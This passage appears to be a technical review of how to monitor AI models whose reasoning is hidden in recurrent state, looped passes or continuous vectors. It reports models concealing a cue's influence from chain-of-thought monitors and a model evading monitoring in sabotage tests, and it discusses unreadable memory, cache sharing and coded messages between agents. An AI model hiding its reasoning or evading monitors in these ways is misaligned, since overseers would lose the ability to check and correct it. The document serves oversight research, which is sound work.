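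Kimi K3 uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, which has a separate decay factor for each coordinate of the key (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). In the example, it could halve (4, 0) and leave (0, 2) unchanged.

Decay affects when a monitor should read the state. If the decay factor *α* is 0.99 at every token and the layer never refreshes an entry, less than 1% of it remains after 500 tokens. A probe that reads the state only at the end of a run could miss an entry that influenced the model earlier.

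### Counting steps up and along

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the opaque serial depth of a recurrent model (its longest unreadable run of computation) by following paths through the model. Each step in a path goes either up to the next layer or right to the next token.

In an attention layer, a path that goes right also goes up. Layer 20 at token 900 can use what layer 20 stored at token 100, but the result goes on to layer 21. After *L* layers the path reaches the output, however many tokens it has skipped over. In a recurrent layer, the state at token 101 depends on the same layer's state at token 100, so a path can go right without using up a layer. It can therefore make *L* moves up and *T* moves right:

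- attention: *L* moves of depth log *T* + log *D* each, or O(*L*(log *T* + log *D*))
- recurrence: *L* + *T* moves of depth log *D* each, or O((*L* + *T*) log *D*)

The recurrent bound adds the number of tokens to the number of layers because a path never goes back down to an earlier layer. With 48 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the attention bound is 48 × (17 + 12) = 1,392, ignoring constant factors. The recurrent bound is (131,072 + 48) × 12, or about 1.6 million.

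This bound is far too high for Mamba and gated delta networks. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a circuit can compute their states in parallel, although software usually computes them one token at a time. The reason is visible if the delta update is rearranged, with *I* for the identity matrix:

- *Sₜ* = *Sₜ*₋₁*Aₜ* + *Bₜ*, where *Aₜ* = *αₜ*(*I* − *βₜkₜkₜ*ᵀ) and *Bₜ* = *βₜvₜkₜ*ᵀ

Neither *Aₜ* nor *Bₜ* depends on the state, so a circuit can merge two neighbouring updates into one of the same form without first computing the state. It can keep merging the results in pairs, as it would to sum a long list of numbers. For 131,072 tokens, this takes 17 rounds.

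Each round takes little computation in Mamba, which only multiplies matching entries. In a delta network, each round multiplies two matrices. For the 128 × 128 matrices in Kimi K3, that takes about 8 steps, one for the products and seven for the sums. At the model's full context of about a million tokens, 20 rounds take about 160 steps per layer, while an attention layer needs about 20 steps to sum over the same tokens. By this rough count, the 69 recurrent layers add about 11,000 steps, compared with about 1,400 for the sums in 69 attention layers.

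Sheffield and colleagues call this extra depth "somewhat concerning", though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers. That seems right, because the merged steps all perform one simple kind of update, with no neurons in between, but the model has still learned what to write into the state and when to erase it.

Theory gives some idea of what such a layer could track silently. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) recounts a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear recurrent networks can't solve parity (whether a list contains an odd number of ones) if their updates have only positive eigenvalues. In the formula above, an update multiplies the value stored under a key of length 1 by *α*(1 − *β*). If *β* can't exceed 1, this factor is never negative, so the layer can't track parity by flipping the sign of a stored value. Letting *β* go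 up to 2 removes that limit. An evaluator should therefore check the range of the gates as well as the number of layers.

### Reading and steering recurrent models

Some tools built for transformers also work on these models. For example, Goodfire's reward-hacking probes worked on Kimi K3, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work that transferred several interpretability methods to recurrent models. The paper's own experiments show why a designer still has to examine the recurrent layers separately.

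Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has three recurrent (gated delta) layers for every attention layer, an attention layer looks up the answer. To find out what determines where that layer looks, they ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They then copied the output of one block of three recurrent layers from the first run into the second, at the last token only. When they copied the output of the block just before that attention layer, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. Copying the output of any other block had no effect. Transplanting the recurrent state of the block just before the attention layer also redirected the answer.

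The recurrent layers determine what the attention layer retrieves, so an investigator who records only the attention weights would see which entry an agent looked up, such as a password, but not how the recurrent layers selected it.

By contrast, switching the same block off reduced the attention layer's weight on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, removing the corresponding block cut accuracy to 13%. A designer who wants to stop a model from retrieving something therefore can't assume that disabling one block will be enough, particularly in a large model. Zeng and colleagues found that, across six sizes of Qwen3.5, larger models spread this work over a chain of blocks.

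Surprisingly, the blocks worked across model families. Qwen's block restored accuracy to between 92% and 94% when it replaced the corresponding block in Granite 4.0, a hybrid that uses Mamba-2 layers, even though neither model was retrained. A monitor for this mechanism might transfer more easily than most probes do, but the task, retrieving a word from a list, is synthetic and much simpler than planning an attack.

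Steering can also act on the recurrent state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tried to make models report a chosen target instead of the original by pushing their activations along the difference between the two. In models with recurrent layers, the edit changed both the residual stream and the recurrent state. It succeeded in 426 of 446 cases for Mamba-1, 333 of 335 for Mamba-2, 677 of 728 for Mamba-3 and all 621 for Nemotron 3.5. It succeeded in 298 of 399 cases for Pythia, a transformer with only a residual stream.

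These counts don't prove that recurrent models are easier to steer, since the models differ in other ways and Pythia was edited in only one place. But the effect also appeared when the researchers edited only the recurrent state, so the state is a usable place to intervene. The results also depend on the method, since an earlier version that swapped coordinates between the two representations worked in only 130 of the 621 Nemotron cases.

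*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) provides much weaker evidence. It rescaled selected activations in Mamba-130M, a very small model, by factors from 0.1 to 100. The two best factors raised accuracy by 1.5% and 0.4%, and picking the best of many settings could produce gains of that size by chance.

According to vLLM (2026), Kimi K3's layers can retrieve representations that earlier blocks of layers wrote, instead of relying on a single running residual stream. This also complicates steering. If an engineer removes a direction from the stream after layer 40, a later layer might recover it from a copy made before the edit. The engineer would have to edit the stored copies too, or check that the direction doesn't reappear.

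### Memory that outlasts a session

A recurrent state normally disappears when a request ends. If a model also saves vectors and loads them in a later session, no formula in *L*, *T* and *D* can bound its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the model can read a stored vector, process it further and write it back, so each item in memory can contain the result of more and more unreadable computation. If each daily session adds one pass through a model with a depth of 3,936, the longest path reaches about 1.4 million after a year. Counting the writes would give a bound, but the researchers expect it to be too high to be reassuring.

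Text memories don't have this effect, because each one is a point that a monitor can read. For example, Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3 say that software has to send the model's earlier written reasoning back with each new message. In the model card's example, the model lists five numbers in its reasoning and tells the user three of them. The user then asks for the other two, which both the model and a text monitor can read in the returned reasoning.

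Sheffield and colleagues consider vector memory somewhat less worrying than latent reasoning because the loop runs more slowly, but they still count it towards depth. They mention an alternative definition that would ignore loops that run only daily or weekly. That definition would be a poor choice for a control design, since an agent that works for months could repeat such loops many times.

Some systems use test-time training, which stores memory in the model's weights by training the model slightly as it works on a task. Sheffield and colleagues worry most about versions in which the original training also teaches the model to make these updates useful later, since the model could learn to leave itself unreadable notes. Changing the weights can also shift the activations that a probe reads, so a designer would have to keep rechecking the probe during long tasks.

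### Sharing a cache

In an ordinary transformer, a layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point to a proposed looped transformer as an exception, because it shares cache entries between its passes over a token.

Suppose such a model makes eight passes per token but has only four cache slots, so pass 5 overwrites what pass 1 stored. The next token's first pass then reads the result of the previous token's fifth pass. The model builds on that result for four more passes and stores a new result for the following token. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest unreadable path grows to about 4,000 passes, even though each token gets only eight. The model still has to write tokens to gain this depth, but those tokens could be filler while the real reasoning continues in the cache.

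A limit on passes per token therefore doesn't limit the depth of a whole run. OpenAI's assurance that GPT-6 Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth would rule out this kind of sharing if it refers to a complete run, but not if it refers to a single token. Companies that report depth should specify whether they mean depth per token or over a whole run, and how the cache works.

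Sharing between agents is harder to detect from depth because it adds so little. Suppose agent B, the 48-layer model from before, can attend to agent A's cache as well as its own, and each cache covers 131,072 tokens. B's layer 20 reads what A's layer 20 stored, so the longest path still goes up through 48 layers. The only added depth comes from summing over twice as many tokens, which takes one more step per layer and raises the total from 3,936 to 3,984, or 1.2%. But B can now access everything A stored about its text, including conclusions that A never wrote down. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to disclose depth, this kind of sharing, and any messages or shared memories in the form of vectors.

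Depth does increase if A sends B a vector from its last layer, B processes it from the first layer up, and B replies in the same way, because each message then adds a full pass. Sheffield and colleagues' other measure, the total computation in a connected group, covers both cases. Linking 1,000 agents through their caches would multiply this total by about 1,000. They warn that developing deeply recurrent models may take a lot of research, but connecting them through vectors afterwards could be easy.

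### Three ways to monitor unreadable state

**Probing state and memory updates.** A probe can score each update to a recurrent state, or each vector before software saves it to memory or sends it to another agent. Software can hold back suspicious vectors, but this adds delay and loses some memories when the probe is wrong. Recurrent states are harder to probe because they are large. Each recurrent layer in Kimi K3 has 96 heads (units that work in parallel), and each head has a 128 × 128 state. A linear probe on one layer's full state would need about 1.6 million weights, compared with 7,168 for the residual stream, and would easily overfit a small set of examples. A smaller probe could multiply one head's state by a single learned key and score the resulting value, using only 256 weights. A designer should first test whether either probe finds anything that a residual-stream probe misses.

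When two requests begin with the same text, the serving software may load a saved state for the second one instead of processing the shared tokens again. A probe that keeps a running score would not run on those tokens, so the software has to save the probe's score along with the state.

**Requiring text between sessions and agents.** This rule keeps the depth at one pass and allows the use of ordinary text monitors, but text carries much less information than internal state. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3's attention cache takes up about 27 KB per token, while a token of text holds about 17 bits. A 500-token message therefore carries about 1 KB at most, compared with 13.5 MB of cache for the same tokens. The sender also needs time to write the message, and the receiver has to process it. Agents could still hide a code in the wording.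 Software could paraphrase each message to disrupt the code, with moderate overhead because messages are much rarer than reasoning steps. The rule doesn't limit the state inside a recurrent layer.

**Logging the state for later.** A recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, and LMSYS notes that software can't run it backwards to an earlier position. To recover the state at a given token, an investigator needs either a copy saved at that token or an earlier copy and the inputs that followed it. To rerun the whole model from a saved state, the investigator also needs the attention layers' cache, because those layers read entries for every earlier token. Entries in this cache never change, so one copy from the end of the run is enough. The figures below are for a 100,000-token run on Kimi K3, based on the sizes LMSYS gives.

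| What the company saves | Storage | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| State after every token | 43 TB | read any state directly |
| Inputs to every state update | 680 GB | rebuild any state without rerunning the whole model |
| State every 1,000 tokens, plus the attention cache and the text | 46 GB | rerun at most 1,000 tokens |
| Text only | under 1 MB | rerun everything up to the incident |

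Saving the state every 1,000 tokens, together with the attention cache, looks like the best compromise for high-risk runs. LMSYS's software already takes regular snapshots for reuse and deletes old ones to free space, so a company could copy some to permanent storage before they are deleted. For other runs, saving only the text may be enough, unless the session loaded a stored memory or another agent's cache, which the company would have to save too.

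A rerun also has to reproduce the original arithmetic. LMSYS's engineers first recalculated one of the gates with a slightly different formula, and the state gradually drifted from the original even though every output looked correct. They fixed this by storing the gate values from the first run. Because outputs can look correct despite such drift, investigators should compare a rebuilt state with a saved one before drawing conclusions from it.

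## Looped transformers: monitoring each pass through the layers

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times, whereas a recurrent layer carries its state from token to token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, sends every token through its 22 layers twice. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, explained in September 2026 that this takes as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model but requires storing only 22 layers of weights. Each pass also needs its own entries in the key-value cache. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192. Huginn, a research model, repeats only a block of four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after.

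Estimates of how much compute looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, cites studies in which looped models performed as well as ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, in which looping reduced training compute by about 7% to 18% when models were matched on compute per token, parameters and cache size. Even the smaller saving gives developers a reason to use loops, and every extra pass adds to the model's opaque serial depth.

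### Carry loops and re-read loops

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, divide these models by how the text gets into the loop. In a carry loop, the text enters once, as the starting state. In a re-read loop, the starting state is random and the model receives the text again at every pass:

- carry loop: *h*₀ = the text's token vectors, and *hₜ*₊₁ = *f*(*hₜ*)
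- re-read loop: *s*₀ = random numbers, and *sₜ*₊₁ = *f*(*sₜ*, *e*), where *e* is an encoding of the text

Here *f* is the looped block and *t* counts the passes. Ouro and LoopUS are carry loops. LoopUS's developers made it by converting an ordinary Qwen model. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo are re-read loops. Their developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so these models learned to reach the right token from any starting state, given enough passes. Ouro's developers always trained it with four passes.

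### Reading a pass with the model's own output layer

The logit lens is an approximation in an ordinary transformer because the output layer wasn't trained to read the residual stream after, say, layer 20 of 40. In a looped model, every pass ends at the same layer, so an engineer can take the state after any pass, run it through the layers that normally follow the loop, and get the token the model would have produced if it had stopped there. Reading the state partway through the looped block is still an approximation.

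This reading correctly shows what the model would output at that point, but that output may be poor. LoopUS predicted the next token of a prompt correctly 24% of the time after its first pass and 42% after its second. The readings also leave out most of the state. A commenter on the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that each pass gives a single token, which is much worse for monitoring than a more or less coherent written chain of thought. Olszowiec and colleagues describe earlier work on Huginn in which the readings oscillated and showed no clear chain of reasoning.

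### When the loop decides on a token

Olszowiec and colleagues examined every pass of eight models on mathematics, arithmetic, questions about text passages, and a mix of harmful and harmless requests. They counted a token as decided at the first pass after which the model's top choice never changed.

| Model | Loop | Layers in the loop | Passes run | Answer tokens decided at pass 1 | About 90% decided by |
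|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, four versions | carry | 24 or 48 | 6 | 76–89% | pass 2 or 3 on most tasks |
| Parcae | re-read | 8 | 8 | 76–89% | pass 2 or 3 on most tasks |
| Rec-OLMo | re-read | 6 | 16 | 76–89% | pass 2 or 3 on most tasks |
| LoopUS | carry | 25 | 20 | 33% | pass 2 |
| Huginn | re-read | 4 | 16 | 33% | pass 8 to 11 |

The range of 76% to 89% covers all six models in the first three rows. Huginn's output may settle later partly because its first pass is short. A token has gone through only eight layers after that pass, including the ordinary layers before and after the loop, compared with 24 or 48 in Ouro. Pass length can't be the whole explanation, since a token in LoopUS has gone through 28.

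In the six early-deciding models, 73% to 88% of the change in the output probabilities came after the model had settled on a token. The later passes therefore mostly raised that token's probability. The top token didn't change more often on harder problems, except in Huginn, where it changed more often as the numbers in arithmetic problems got longer.

These results are somewhat reassuring about silent reasoning in small looped models. However, many tokens in any text are easy to predict. If a model writes a 400-token plan and settles on 76% to 89% of the tokens at the first pass, later passes still change 44 to 96 tokens, and those may be the ones that matter. The rest of the state may also keep changing after the top token is fixed.

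Another of the team's tests suggests that it hasn't. They gave the models prompts that stated the answer to a question and measured how strongly the last prompt token attended to the answer. In the first pass, no model attended more to the answer than to an average part of the text. Within two more passes, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer rose 16-fold, to about twice the average.

### Where a monitor should read

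Olszowiec and colleagues didn't build a monitor, so the advice here is an inference from their measurements.

Logging the top token after every pass is worth doing because it takes little storage. At four bytes per token, a four-pass model needs 16 bytes for each token it writes, or 1.6 megabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens. Saving Ouro's full state after each pass would take about 1.6 gigabytes for the same run. An investigator could use the small log to find the positions where the top token changed after the first pass, and recompute the full state only there.

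A probe should read more than the first pass. In Ouro-1.4B, a probe for whether the model is using a particular piece of information would probably miss it at pass 1 and find it at pass 3. The final pass isn't always the best one to read. The two Ouro models with reasoning training predicted prompt tokens best at the first or second pass on most datasets, and got worse with further passes. In Huginn, where decisions form gradually, designers should sample passes throughout the loop. They should choose between passes by recall on held-out examples, as they would choose between layers in an ordinary model.

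One probe may work for several passes. The team found that attention heads, the units that look up information in earlier tokens, kept their roles from pass to pass in all eight models. In the carry loops, the heads shifted somewhat, but in nearly the same way on every prompt, so a separate cut-off for each pass might be enough to correct for the shift.

Good scores at every pass can still be misleading. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a tiny looped model (2.3 million parameters) on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. Probes at every pass reached an AUROC of 1.0, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input vectors alone. The probes could therefore have been detecting only the leak in the input, not the model's reasoning. A designer should run the same controls before concluding that a probe detects reasoning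 in the loop.

### Why one edit at the start may wash out

Olszowiec and colleagues also added random noise to the last prompt token's state at the start of the loop. The Ouro models' answers stayed intact when the noise was as large as the state. With noise twice that size, the carry loops still wrote fluent text, but their refusals became unreliable. Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of the safety prompts instead of 73%, although most of the changed answers misread the request or never answered it. With noise four times the size of the state, every carry loop produced broken or unrelated text.

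The re-read loops refused and gave broken answers at their usual rates even when the noise was 50 times the size of the state, though the wording of their answers changed. The comparison with carry loops isn't quite like for like, because noise in a carry loop damages the text itself, while noise in a re-read loop is added to a state that was random to begin with. The team added no noise to the encoded text, *e*.

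The difference matters for steering, which the study didn't test. Suppose the state of a re-read loop were a single number, and each pass halved it and added *e*. With *e* = 3, the state would approach 6 from any starting point. Adding 4 to the starting state would shift the result by only 0.25 after four passes and 0.016 after eight. Adding 4 before every pass would produce a shift that approached 4 instead of fading. Adding 2 to *e* once, before the first pass, would have the same effect because the loop reuses *e* in every pass.

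Real loops are far more complicated, and an edit would last longer in a model that settles slowly, such as Huginn. Some of its effect could also persist in the keys and values that the early passes stored. Still, given the noise results, a single edit at the start of a re-read loop will probably have little effect on the answer. An engineer should repeat the edit at every pass or apply it to *e*, starting at a low strength in either case.

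A carry loop can't cancel differences in its starting state as freely, because those differences distinguish one prompt from another. A single edit is therefore more likely to persist, but also more likely to do damage. Refusals failed before fluency did, so an operator who steers such a model should test its refusals at the steering strength in use rather than rely on the text looking normal.

### Whether more passes make written reasoning less revealing

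Looped models can also write out a chain of thought, so a text monitor may still work. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether text monitoring works less well when the model makes more passes, in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used Ouro because it was the only open model they knew of that could reason well and run with different numbers of passes.

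In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that the model should take into account. A second language model flagged any chain of thought that showed the first model had relied on this cue. The researchers also ran versions in which they told the first model to conceal the cue's influence.

A model sometimes gets the answer right without using the cue, so a fair score can't require a flag on every correct run. For each question, the researchers calculated:

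- *R* = (success rate with the cue − success rate without it) / success rate with the cue
- score = share of successful runs with the cue that the monitor flags / *R*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the model succeeds in all four runs with the cue and in one of four without it. Then *R* = (1 − 0.25) / 1 = 0.75. If the monitor flags two of the four successful runs, the score is 0.5 / 0.75, or 67%.

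When told to conceal the cue, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scored much lower with eight passes than with its usual four on three tasks:

| Task | Score, 4 passes | Score, 8 passes | Correct, 4 passes | Correct, 8 passes | Tokens written, 4 passes | Tokens written, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 7,082 | 7,432 |
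| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 7,693 | 8,033 |

On the other five tasks, scores stayed fairly stable. Shorter reasoning can't explain the falls in the table, because the model wrote slightly more with eight passes. Across all tasks and both sizes of Ouro, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between changes in the score and changes in accuracy or length. In the examples they read, the model with more passes more often treated the user's guess as a check on its own work, or didn't mention it.

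The extra passes didn't make the smaller model noticeably better at the tasks. Its average success rate on them when told to conceal the cue was 66.7% with four passes and 67.2% with eight, so there is little sign that it was solving more of each problem silently. Ouro was trained with four passes, and Olszowiec's team found that its predictions get worse beyond that. A model trained to use eight could behave differently in either direction. The size of the fall on the logic task is also uncertain, because the task had at most 50 questions. An operator who changes the number of passes should measure the text monitor's recall again, even though the weights haven't changed.

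Wang and colleagues then compared Nanbeige4.2-3B with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When told to conceal the cue, Nanbeige averaged 78.8%, while the others ranged from 66.2% to 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored 81.4%, higher than all six. The models differ in training data and in many other ways, and Nanbeige makes only two passes through its layers, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that make many passes. But it does count against the idea that any amount of looping makes a model hard to monitor.

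### GPT-6 Astra

The question became urgent in early September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" if the report was true. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was less worried about Astra than about the precedent. He warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard on monitorability.

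Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra has a loop. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that an ordinary model with more layers would also fit Pachocki's statement.

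OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. Most of the decrease came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs. Among long chains of similar length, the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol mostly closed. The gap remained in two sets of tests, where Astra gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that something in the prompt had influenced. Ouro did much the same when it made more passes through its layers.

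Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning far better than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI asked the models to follow arbitrary rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it succeeded more often than Sol. However, in one set of sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. It also found that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions when nobody told it to misbehave.

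Outside researchers estimated how long a task Astra can complete half the time with no written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts this at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed it would fail them all. Without these, the main estimate was 2.5 hours. It is clearer that Astra improved than by how much. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought*, also found Astra much better than Sol at questions that take several linked steps.

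### Architecture or capability

Raschka argues that capability is the likelier cause of short chains of thought, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and so writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doesn't think that makes Sol much less interpretable. But a short chain of thought gives a monitor less to read whatever the reason, so his explanation doesn't make short chains safe to rely on. It also doesn't account for Astra's greater control over the text.

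OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain that increase in control, which occurred especially during reinforcement learning. It doesn't say the same about Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, although it found that this ability and the control rose together. So OpenAI's assurance covers only part of the fall in monitorability.

Pachocki's factor of two doesn't settle the matter either, because even a modest increase in depth could have had a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites research suggesting that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without writing. At that rate, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, raising GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19, which is within the range estimated for Astra. The calculation assumes that GPT-5.5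 is about as deep as GPT-4 and that Astra is twice as deep, neither of which is public. It also assumes that repeated layers help as much as new ones, though the post expects them to help less. The researchers behind the 1.3 figure aren't very confident in it.

Better training can also improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps, even if its depth stays the same. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points when researchers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to each prompt. In an ordinary transformer, extra prompt tokens allow more parallel work but don't lengthen the longest chain of steps, so depth isn't the only limit on silent reasoning.

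The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, raised a different concern. Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of passes is low for now but easy to increase. How serious this is depends on the kind of loop. Huginn's developers ran it with up to 64 passes, twice its average in training, and its results on mathematics and coding problems kept improving with extra passes after its score on a test of common sense had levelled off. Ouro got worse at predicting text beyond four passes, so it would probably need more training to benefit from a higher number. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which kind Astra resembles, if it has a loop at all.

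The post also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who doubts that a limit on depth offers much protection unless the limit is very low. The number of passes may not even determine the depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that Huginn's paper describes an option to share cache entries between passes, which creates the unreadable paths from token to token described earlier.

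If Astra has a loop, OpenAI could test the architectural explanation by training two smaller models on the same data, one with a loop and one without, and comparing what each can do without written reasoning and how often a monitor catches its misbehaviour. The company hasn't published such a comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the results as a reason to develop auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought, and the company is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring. For a looped model, those methods would have to work on every pass that can affect the output.

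## Models that reason in continuous vectors instead of text

A looped transformer still turns its state into a token after its last pass. A latent-reasoning model can skip that step and feed the vector from its last layer straight back in as the next input, so a whole stretch of reasoning produces no text. "Neuralese" is a common name for this unwritten reasoning. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes the alarm over neuralese that followed the reports about GPT-6 Astra. However, those reports described a looped transformer, which works differently from the models below.

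### Feeding a vector back as the next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". With *h* for the model's last vector and *W* for its output matrix, Coconut uses two kinds of step:

- written step: next input = the input vector of the token chosen from *Wh*
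- latent step: next input = *h*

The software puts a marker after the question to start latent reasoning. After a fixed number of vectors, often six, it inserts a second marker and the model answers in text. With six vectors, the longest chain of computation without readable text spans about seven forward passes.

Coconut learns from written solutions in stages. It first trains on the full written reasoning. Each later stage replaces one more written step, starting from the first, with one or more vectors, until no written steps remain. Only the remaining text counts towards the training loss. Hao and colleagues point out that this rewards the vectors for helping to predict what comes next, and doesn't require them to preserve the steps they replaced. An engineer can still apply the logit lens by calculating *Wh* for each vector, but nothing in the training makes the resulting tokens meaningful.

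### Training the vectors from written reasoning

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a single model in two roles. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. The total loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's loss, the student's loss and a third term that compares the two:

- distillation loss = average over all layers of |*h*(teacher) − *h*(student)| at the colon in "The answer is:"

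The teacher's activations at the colon draw on all the written steps, so the student has to get similar information from its vectors to match them. Without the loss term that trains the student to do this, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. A version that wrote out its reasoning scored 44.1% but took 0.17 seconds per problem, compared with 0.062 seconds for the version that used vectors. This difference in speed gives developers a commercial reason to want models that reason in vectors.

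CODI doesn't specify what any single vector should contain. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, added a decoder, a second language model that has to write out reasoning step *sₖ* from vector *zₖ* alone:

- step loss = −(log *p*(*s*₁ | *z*₁) + log *p*(*s*₂ | *z*₂) + …)

The step loss was added because Coconut's training became unstable with more vectors. With five vectors, accuracy fell to 12.5%, and the vectors became nearly identical and lost information about operators such as plus and minus. The step loss prevented this and raised Coconut's accuracy on GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%. Developers normally discard the decoder after training, but a control design could keep it to translate the vectors into text.

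*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classifies Coconut and CODI as weakly supervised and SIM-CoT as strongly supervised. Strong supervision might make a model easier to monitor, since each vector has to correspond to a written step.

### A test with hints

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this in August 2026. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 18 but I'm curious to hear what you think" to each question. A monitor then had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. To get the correct label, they ran the model on the same question with and without the hint:

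- *Y* = 1 if the answer with the hint matches the hint and differs from the answer without it; otherwise *Y* = 0

*Y* is 1 if the model answers 12 on its own and 18 after the hint, and 0 if it answers 18 both times. The monitor has access only to the run with the hint. The hint was always correct in these tests. A model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer by itself, so repeating a wrong hint would reveal that the model relied on it.

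All the models were versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in six latent vectors, one trained with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT. The tasks came from GSM8k and from ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

Some of these models initially didn't rely on hints. For example, the hint lowered CODI's accuracy in mathematics from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned every model to use hints, after which CODI scored 54.4% without the hint and 94.5% with it. They saved copies of each model throughout this training, so the comparison covers both weak and strong reliance on hints.

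They compared several monitors:

- A simple rule flags every answer that matches the hint.
- An off-the-shelf language model, Qwen3-14B, judges the written reasoning.
- A text classifier, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reads the question, the answer and any written reasoning. For the latent models, other versions also read the top ten logit-lens tokens for each vector, or the text from SIM-CoT's decoder.
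- An activation probe reads several layers at the tokens of the answer.

The table shows average AUROC. The monitors weren't trained on SVAMP, a set of mathematics problems similar to GSM8k, or SIQA, a set of everyday questions similar to ECQA. Ferreira and colleagues report the scores on these two new sets and the change from the original ones, so the GSM8k and ECQA scores were calculated by subtraction and could be off by 0.01.

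| Model and monitor | GSM8k | SVAMP (new) | ECQA | SIQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, text classifier | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning, text classifier | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, text classifier | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, classifier with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
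| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT, text classifier | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT, classifier with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT, classifier with decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

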